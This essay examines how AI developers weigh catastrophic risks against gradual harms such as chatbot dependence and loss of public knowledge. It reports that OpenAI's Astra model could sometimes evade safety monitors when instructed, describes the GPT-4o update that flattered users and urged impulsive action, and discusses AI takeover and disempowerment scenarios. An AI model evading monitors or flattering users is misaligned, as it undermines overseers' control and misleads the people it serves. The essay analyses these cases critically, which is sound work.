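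Rating errors of a single level could greatly inflate the count of severe conversations. The researchers report about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, of which 1,140 were rated severe and roughly 6,000 moderate. If the classifier had mistakenly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, about 600 of the 1,140 severe ratings should have been moderate. The screening step can instead cause undercounting, because in a separate check it removed about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe.

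Developers could reduce this uncertainty fairly cheaply by having people check a few thousand ratings, using conversations that users had chosen to share as feedback. Replacing the invented injury rate with a measured one would be harder, because a developer would have to find out what happened to people after they closed the chat. Interviews with a random sample of consenting users would give a first estimate, although people experiencing a delusion might not recognise or report the harm.

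### The evidence that developers accept for a pathogen

Nobody has measured the injury rate for AI-assisted pandemics either, because none has happened. Developers rely on *proxies*, results that they can measure now and that should indicate a later harm. The evidence on warm chatbots can be set out in the same way:

| Link in the argument | Help with a pathogen | A chatbot that seeks a relationship |
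|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Experts mark its answers | Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on 100 prompts |
| The effect on the user | Trials can compare novices with and without the model | Warmer versions increased attachment over four weeks |
| The harm that follows | No AI-assisted case so far, but natural epidemics show what a pathogen can do | No discernible benefit after a month; a tiny link to lower well-being after a year |
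| How many people it affects | Unknown number of attackers, perhaps millions of victims | Very many users, but an unknown share harmed |

Evidence on a model's behaviour and its immediate effect on users can at least be compared across models. Kirk and colleagues compared the model in their trial with models already on sale. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly warmer than their unadjusted one, and from 2023 to 2025 models' behaviour became more relationship-seeking. A developer could run the same 100 prompts on a new model before releasing it.

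The difference is in the third row. If someone releases a highly contagious and deadly virus, nobody doubts that people will die. It is much less certain that a person who feels attached to a chatbot will have a worse life, and trials so far offer only weak evidence of this. That uncertainty is a good reason to demand more evidence before a developer holds back a model for being warm, but it doesn't mean the harm can't be measured. Researchers have measured several of its steps, and the results are mostly small, mixed or too short-term to settle the matter.

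A developer has to act on pandemic risk before a pandemic happens, but it can wait longer for evidence on users' dependence on AI. That evidence will be no better in 2030 unless someone follows users for years.

Developers also apply different standards to unusual users depending on the type of harm. In biology, a model that gives no useful help to 999 people can still be dangerous if it helps one capable attacker, so an average result is not very reassuring. The trials on loneliness mostly report averages, which could hide serious harm to a few people if a chatbot slightly helps many others. In exploratory results, Fang and colleagues found that people more prone to emotional attachment tended to end the month lonelier, while those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it. A trial that recruited mainly such people and followed them for a year would be more comparable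 to a test of whether a model can help the rare person who wants to make a weapon.

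## Whether catastrophe should come first

Most arguments for ranking catastrophe first start from the premise that a developer can't wait for an engineered pandemic before acting on the risk of one. Some of the ranking's most serious critics agree that catastrophe matters most, but they think gradual harm can also lead to it.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

People have made most technologies safe by letting them fail and then fixing the cause. When a crack brings down an airliner, for example, investigators find it and airlines check the rest of their fleets for the same fault. This can't work for an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind people's views on AI risk, records the argument that with uncontrolled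 superintelligence "there is no second chance".

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on slower problems until later, because society would have time to understand them and could use powerful AI to help solve them. Davidson argues that it might be too late to stop an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup by the time it was obvious, and that the people or AI systems behind it would be fighting back.

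Catastrophes also dominate a calculation of expected harm because they are so large. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. If all of that 5% meant extinction, the expected toll would be 400 million deaths (5% of 8 billion). At the invented rate of 5,000 suicides a year used earlier, dependence on chatbots would take 80,000 years to kill as many people. If the chance of extinction were only 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would still be 800,000 deaths, or 160 years of those suicides. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

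A narrow list is also easier to enforce. The Frontier Model Forum argues that extreme risks suit the methods of safety engineering, which depend on clear thresholds and tests. If a company promised to hold back any model that "weakens public knowledge", its staff would have no agreed way to tell whether it had kept the promise.

Other institutions may be better placed than AI developers to deal with slow harms. Chin modelled a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers, and concluded that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream of developers, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. An AI company can't set unemployment benefits, for example, but nobody else can easily test whether an unreleased model can help with weapons, so it makes some sense for the company to do that first.

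Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who rejected OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion, describes two phases of danger in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. People lose everything if they fail in the first phase, and if they get through it, they must then keep control of the future while AI becomes better than they are at almost everything. This is a reason to work on the first phase now, but not to ignore gradual loss of control, because Mowshowitz expects the second phase to be extremely hard.

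The best reasons for putting catastrophe first are its size and irreversibility, but a loss that takes 30 years can be as large and as permanent as one that takes a day. Speed matters because it affects whether anyone has time to respond, so the case for treating slow harms differently depends on whether people would notice them while they could still act.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

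In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writing about AI catastrophe considers only the *decisive* kind, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. The standard example is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and seizes the world's resources and removes anyone who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

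In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many less severe disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Society may partly recover along the way. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments keep their citizens under constant surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too distrustful to cooperate, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

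A typical safety framework would list a cyberattack on the power grid but not the earlier loss of trust. Yet a company can't estimate how many people the attack would kill without assuming something about the society it hits. A week without power might kill far fewer people if they believe the instructions they hear on the radio and check on their neighbours. Gradual harms such as loss of trust therefore affect how severe the listed catastrophes would be.

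Kasirzadeh replies to two objections, but neither reply is conclusive. The first objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that societies can't recover from them. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity reflects the real world, and she calls for monitors in each sector to share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole system. Sharing data would be useful, but she acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs to look for.

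*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It treats today's social and political harms from AI as risk factors, which make other disasters more likely or harder to manage even if they don't cause a collapse themselves.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They begin with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is deliberate control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible and perhaps more important part is that these systems have always needed human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, the systems have less reason to serve people:

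| System | Why it serves people now | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn wages and spend them. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP | Less money reaches workers, so firms have less reason to make what people want |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | Taxes on AI profits fund the state, and AI systems do its policing and administration |
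| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people |

People as a whole could lose influence even if nobody planned it, no AI system sought power, and each system did exactly what its owner asked. A firm that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind a rival.

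The three systems could also make each other worse. Suppose AI replaced most workers, and a government responded by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a generous income. That would solve the immediate problem, but people would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the government would have to stay responsive to voters just when it needed them less.

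Their most concrete evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue, where governments that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway has stayed democratic with a great deal of oil money, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

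Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment might look pleasant. A retired couple could have a good income, excellent medical care and a vote, while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who passed them.

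Whether the couple's situation is a catastrophe depends on whether their country could change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone doesn't prove this, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. OpenAI similarly requires that a slow harm be irremediable, so gradual disempowerment could in principle meet that one of its criteria.

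By this argument, the young man who asks a chatbot how to vote matters beyond his own case. Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario as a more permanent and structural form of the disempowerment they looked for in single conversations. One person who stops forming his own views makes no difference to a government, but if most voters did the same, elections would be a weaker check on whoever controlled the advice. A ranking that treats the young man's loss of judgement as a separate, lesser harm could therefore underestimate a catastrophic risk.

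### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an AI-related disaster is 0.5% each year. The chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is then 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If weaker public knowledge raised the yearly chance to 0.7%, the 20-year chance would be 13.1%. If the yearly chance instead rose evenly from 0.5% to 0.7% over the period, the 20-year chance would be about 11.3%.

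Public knowledge could have this effect by changing the chance that society fails to contain a dangerous incident. If there is a 5% chance each year of such an incident, such as the release of an engineered virus, and a 10% chance that society fails to contain it, the yearly chance of disaster is 5% times 10%, or 0.5%. If local newspapers then close and fewer people believe health officials, the chance of failure might rise to 14%. The yearly chance of disaster would then be 0.7%, even though dangerous incidents are no more common.

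| Chance that society fails to contain an incident | Yearly chance of disaster | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (AI improves public knowledge) | 0.40% | 7.7% |
| 10% (no effect) | 0.50% | 9.5% |
| 10.2% (very small effect) | 0.51% | 9.7% |
| 14% | 0.70% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 1.00% | 18.2% |

Gradual harm could cancel out some or all of what developers achieve with their safeguards. If they prevented one dangerous incident in five, the yearly chance of an incident would fall from 5% to 4%. But if gradual harm raised the chance of failing to contain an incident from 10% to 14%, the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 0.5% to 0.56%. A company that looked only at its safeguards would think the risk had fallen.

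But the table shows equally well that the effect might be too small to matter, or might reduce the risk. Replacing the invented numbers would take at least three kinds of evidence. Developers' records of blocked attempts to get help with weapons could help researchers estimate how often dangerous incidents might occur. Studies that followed similar towns for years could measure how AI affects public knowledge. Comparing how regions with different levels of trust and local news coped with the same epidemic might show how much public knowledge affects containment.

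That last relationship may be the hardest to measure, since places with good newspapers may also have more money and better hospitals. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* leaves quantitative estimates of relative likelihood to future research, and Kasirzadeh proposes simulations as a next step. Until someone produces such numbers, the example justifies studying the connection, but a company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget.

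### Vague chains and missing thresholds

The most common complaint about these scenarios is that they are too abstract. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more of the empirical claims behind them. Davidson makes the same complaint and asks for examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people, such as stopping food production. By contrast, an investigator could check the steps of the gas attack on the railway station one at a time.

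Davidson also challenges the argument for each system. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest for them. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. In culture, people with money would still decide what sold, and others would copy those who were visibly doing well and avoid the habits of those AI had exploited. Davidson finds it hardest to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

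On this view, gradual disempowerment would either require AI that didn't fully serve human interests or end with a few people holding most of the power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a far more alarming guess by the researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and goes extinct as a result. Both numbers are personal judgements, and little data exists that could narrow the gap between them.

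*Gradual Disempowerment* contains partial answers to Davidson. Owning property doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. They also point out that culture shapes what people want, so consumers may not be an independent check on culture. Davidson describes a version of the scenario that seems more plausible, in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing, and companies supply it. This version fits well with the evidence that users give high ratings to conversations that could disempower them.

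Davidson is probably right that the people at the top would be the last to lose control, but this does little to justify the developers' ranking. If gradual disempowerment would leave a few hundred people in charge of everyone else, that would be a very large harm, and most frameworks have no entry for it.

The lack of a threshold is a bigger practical problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws, but they leave open the question of when human influence becomes critically weak. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that the idea needs a formal definition even for military systems alone, and warns that people might not detect the loss of control until after they had given up authority.

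Even a good measure would be hard to turn into a rule about releases. Suppose everyone agreed that AI should make no more than 30% of major corporate decisions. A new model might raise the share only from 24% to 24.3%, because it would mostly replace an older model that did the same work. No single release would cross the limit by much, and the developer could reasonably say that stopping its model would change almost nothing. Limits of this kind seem better suited to governments than to a developer's safety framework, though the law could still require developers to supply the data.

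### Whether societies would adapt

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for leaving out human resistance. Their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that make them better, so people do little about their own decline. Past examples suggest that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. The European Union's labour protections may soften job losses, while China's government can control deployment more tightly.

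This is a good criticism of any forecast that extends current trends for decades, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Jedlička thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause violent conflict or sudden political change, so adaptation may prevent a slow decline and still be very destructive.

Where the resistance in Jedlička's examples worked, it also worked because somebody needed the people resisting. Studios made concessions in 2023 because they couldn't easily make films and television without writers. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios much less. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect AI-powered policing to make protest less effective. So past adaptation is strong evidence about the next few years, when employers and governments will still need most people, but weaker evidence about a time when they might not.

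Davidson's proposal to deal with slow problems as they appear has the same limit. It is sensible when people can still recognise and fix the harm, as when doctors lose a skill they can relearn, but would be a mistake when the harm damages people's ability to notice or respond, as the closure of a town's newspaper does. This suggests ranking gradual harms by how much they damage that ability, which would put the newspaper's closure above many harms that hurt more people in the short run.

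### The complaint that frameworks underestimate catastrophe

Some critics think developers have the opposite fault and worry too little about extreme risks. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns about superintelligent AI, published the review, but the views in it are the writers' own and not the institute's official position. They believe that if anyone built superintelligence with today's understanding, the most likely result would be disaster.

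They object mainly that the companies list dangers instead of estimating the total risk. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a careful person avoids the mines that a detector finds, improves the detector, and allows for mines it can't find. They think the frameworks make a reasonable attempt to avoid known dangers, but find almost nothing in them that allows for unknown ones. No company stated in its framework how much risk it would accept after its safeguards were in place, or described a way to work that out.

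Persuasion is one of Collman and colleagues' main examples. In its framework of March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but said it didn't understand the risk well enough to include it in its commitments. They reply that not understanding a risk is no reason to treat it as small. A company could justify leaving persuasion out by showing that the chance of it causing a catastrophe was below a stated figure. Otherwise, the company should add the uncertainty to its estimate of the total risk.

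Suppose a company lists four dangers and reduces each one's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 0.5%. The listed risks then add up to roughly 2%. If everything not on the list adds another 3%, the company has removed most of the risk it identified, but the total is still about 5%, and more than half of that comes from outside the list. These numbers are also invented, but a company that never estimates the risk from unlisted dangers can't know whether it has a similar problem.

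Collman and colleagues reviewed documents that all five companies have since replaced or were already replacing, including OpenAI's 2023 framework, which did track persuasion. Later documents address part of the criticism. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, and OpenAI estimates likelihood and severity in three of its four legal categories. Putting a number on unknown dangers can also mislead, because a figure with no evidence behind it can look more precise than it is. But the objection to treating unlisted risks as negligible still applies to any framework that doesn't estimate them.

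These critics and Kasirzadeh find some of the same gap, though they start from different concerns. Kasirzadeh wants developers to pay more attention to social harm because it can build up to a catastrophe, while Collman and colleagues want them to be more afraid of catastrophe itself, including kinds that nobody can yet describe. Kasirzadeh's remedy, monitoring social harm across many sectors, would let most AI development continue, but Collman and colleagues would halt any approach whose estimated total risk exceeds its expected benefits.

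### Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics of the ranking believe that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people already suffer. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that such talk diverts policy attention and funding, and encourages people to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. This claim concerns the public, governments and funders, and the evidence differs for each.

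Hoes and Gilardi tested the public's reaction in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

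The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms after headlines about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, possibly chance |
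| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, possibly chance | Up 0.07, no clear effect |
| Their impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, no clear effect |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared when they repeated the measurement with more people. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

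These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, while someone with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on each.

Later work has mostly clarified the question without testing it again. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to communicate AI risk, reports that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as job loss. If warnings of extinction can't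 hold the public's attention for long, they probably don't draw much of it away from other issues.

Governments' agendas offer mixed evidence on whether warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, even though it followed months of warnings about extinction. Days later, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's international AI summit concerned extreme dangers. An international meeting might sensibly concentrate on dangers that cross borders, so the summit doesn't show that governments neglected other harms at home.

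It is also hard to show that talk of catastrophe caused whatever neglect of current harms there is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the distraction argument premise by premise. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract money, the extra money wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from current harms. Companies also have their own reasons to care about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

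Inside a company, competition for resources is easier to imagine. Say a team of 12 testers has four weeks before a launch, or 48 person-weeks of work. If the tests in the safety framework take 45 of them, three are left for all other harms, such as loneliness, even if the testers care about them a great deal. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a similar effect on research. If a field defines safety as preventing future catastrophes, work on present harms counts only when it also helps to prevent a catastrophe, and people who specialise in those harms are left out of the discussion.

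But the company might have employed only four testers if it had never worried about catastrophe. Its list could then have increased the total amount of safety work while reducing the share that went to other harms. Some of the work also addresses both catastrophe and other harms. Kasirzadeh notes that efforts to make AI decisions understandable began with concerns such as unfair treatment and later became part of research on existential risk.

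Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger, because developers don't routinely publish how many people or how much computing power they assign to each kind of harm. OpenAI could test this with its own records from before and after April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its framework. If the staff who had studied persuasion moved to cybersecurity over the following months, the change probably took resources from persuasion research. If they carried on with the same budget, the change mainly affected which results could delay a launch.

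## What happens to harms that rank lower

Outsiders can't see how many staff a developer assigns to each harm, but they can often see how it responds to a bad test result. In August 2026, OpenAI got a bad result for cyberattacks, one of the harms it ranks highest, and responded very differently than it had to bad results for flattery and emotional reliance in 2025.

### Astra's four weeks

On 6 August 2026, after several days of testing, OpenAI staff concluded that they couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so the company had to slow the work until it had those safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

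OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. It also set up automated monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, even in training, and to alert security staff to risky behaviour.

These measures raised computing costs and slowed development. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the Critical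 threshold wasn't the only reason for it. The company restarted a large training run on 28 August.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra as Critical. In one expert-led test, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it started with an ordinary user account on a secure operating system and gained full control.

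OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it, and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI's leaders still judged the safeguards good enough. The company released two later models in November and rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

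The top ranking didn't keep the model off the market for long, but it changed what staff had to prove. OpenAI slowed Astra because it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, even though it hadn't confirmed one and had no evidence that Astra had harmed anyone. For a harm outside the framework, nobody has to show that a model is safe before launch, so the person who suspects a problem usually has to prove it.

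### Rules, tests and monitoring

Developers use four main tools for lower-ranked harms. They write usage policies that set out what customers may not do with a model, and instructions, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how the model should behave. They test their products to check whether the model follows those instructions, and they monitor its use after release for problems.

Usage policies work best when somebody means to do harm. In August 2025, OpenAI said it sent conversations in which users planned to hurt others to a small team of reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. It didn't refer self-harm cases, citing the privacy of such conversations. These measures wouldn't help a widow who gave up her card game for a chatbot, because she isn't breaking any rule.

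Instructions for the model are more relevant to the widow. OpenAI says that its models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users it believes are under 18, it also trains the models to avoid romantic roleplay and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. A chatbot could follow all these instructions and still be her only company every evening, by being pleasant and available.

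OpenAI tests its products offline and online. In the offline tests, it gives a new model difficult conversations, often very long ones in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and checks how the new model continues. These tests can reveal a fault before release but not how common it is. The online measurements, which start only after people are using the model, estimate how often a problem occurs among real users.

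The company can also change the product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions and gives parents some controls. Developers can make such changes without retraining the model, which is one reason they favour fixes after release.

### Anthropic's five kinds of harm

In April 2025, Anthropic published an approach to assessing harms that is broader than its Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, as well as harms to individual autonomy. For each kind, staff consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and who they are, how long it would last, whether AI would cause it or contribute to it, and how feasible it would be to reduce.

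Unlike OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category, these factors don't exclude a harm for being slow or easy to reverse. The widow's isolation would count as psychological harm, and its duration would make it more serious. The young man's habit of asking a chatbot before forming a view would count as a harm to autonomy. The town's loss of its newspaper would count as societal harm, although staff might struggle to decide how much of the damage AI had caused.

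But the approach sets no level of psychological or autonomy harm at which Anthropic must delay a model, no schedule for testing, and no rule for weighing one factor against another. Anthropic described it as a complement to its scaling policy, and the factors are a guide for judgement. Two teams could both apply them correctly to the same chatbot and disagree about whether to release it.

Anthropic does act on some lower-ranked harms. Its Safeguards team is responsible for how Claude handles emotional conversations, and the company has published test results on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. But it has made no advance commitment about which results would be bad enough to stop a launch.

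### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no such commitment in spring 2025, when one of its launches went wrong. On 25 April, ten days after publishing its updated Preparedness Framework, it finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account a week later, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

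OpenAI had run its usual offline tests on the update, including safety tests concerned mainly with serious misuse. It had also compared the new version with the old one on a small group of users, who seemed to like the new one. Staff had tried the model too, and some of these expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in the launch process. Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and they relied on the metrics. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It thought the sycophancy came partly from a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other training signals that limited flattery.

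User ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy and then made it harder to detect. Experiments on sycophancy found that people often like flattery, so a company that trains a model on ratings may reward flattery, and a popularity test may then fail to catch the problem.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it couldn't measure the problem perfectly and comparison tests with users looked good.

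After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI accepted that testers' impressions could be enough to stop a launch over a model's personality. This is hard to reconcile with its Preparedness Framework, which requires a risk to be measurable before it can become a Tracked Category. The two rules serve different purposes, since a Tracked Category commits the company to years of testing and a launch decision concerns one model. Still, OpenAI evidently thinks it can act on a harm that it can't measure well.

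The promise is also much weaker than the rule that slowed Astra. OpenAI didn't say how bad a personality problem would have to be for the promise to apply, or commit to publishing the testers' objections. If managers overruled uneasy testers again, people outside the company might never know.

### Tests for reliance and mental health

OpenAI noted the risk of emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, after some early testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. The company did not add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models until October 2025, when it also added mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania.

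OpenAI began by writing detailed guides to good and bad responses, which outside mental-health experts reviewed, and then trained the model on them. For the tests, OpenAI had another AI model check whether each response broke its policies, for instance by encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI published these scores for two versions of the default model:

| Share of test responses that broke no policy | 15 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
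|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The way OpenAI builds such tests probably exaggerates the very large apparent improvement, because the company chooses conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 10% of sensitive questions at random, and testers collect 1,000 of those failures. An equally good new model would fail on only about 100 of them, so it would appear to have fixed 90% of the problem. OpenAI's models don't fail at random, and the company did retrain this one, so much of the gain is likely real. A fair comparison would also include conversations that weren't chosen because an older model had handled them badly.

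OpenAI also estimated how many people might be at risk. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. Of 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Many of them would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so the figures indicate how many users need a good response rather than how many the chatbot harmed. They also include false alarms, because an automated search for such rare cases produces them.

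Once OpenAI had the tests, it could see when a model got worse. In November 2025, it released a version of GPT-5.1 despite scoring it slightly lower on mental health than the October model, though still higher than the August one. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did better on suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The tests helped the company correct the decline, but only after it had reached users.

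When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, and left the rest for future training. Anthropic again relied partly on the system prompt for Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models. This kind of fix is quick, but companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts, so a companion app could have the model's weakness without Anthropic's correction.

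Good scores on a model test also don't show that the whole product works. OpenAI reported that Astra scored better than its predecessor on all six tests for users under 18, including those on self-harm and emotional reliance. A month later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the teenage version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk". The institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's announcement on 18 August 2026.

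ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert. OpenAI's tests of the model couldn't have caught the missing alerts, because alerts are part of the product built around the model. Some of the 4,000 prompts also predate Astra's release, so the institute's rating doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's scores.

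### Lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws

Lawsuits by families of people who died have put pressure on developers that the safety frameworks don't. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died sued the chatbot service Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to it. The companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026. A settlement compensates the family but doesn't establish when a chatbot's maker is legally responsible for a death.

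In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, four of them over deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, as Digital Watch reported in *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI also promised to improve its responses to users in crisis. In August, it had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which are the kind a dependent user is most likely to have.

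A court can take a single death seriously, so lawsuits usefully complement frameworks that cover only harms above a high severity threshold. But lawsuits work poorly for gradual harm, because a family must connect a particular injury to a particular product and usually needs the chat transcripts to do it. A widow could hardly sue over the loss of a weekly card game, and no resident of a town could show what a missing local newspaper would have uncovered.

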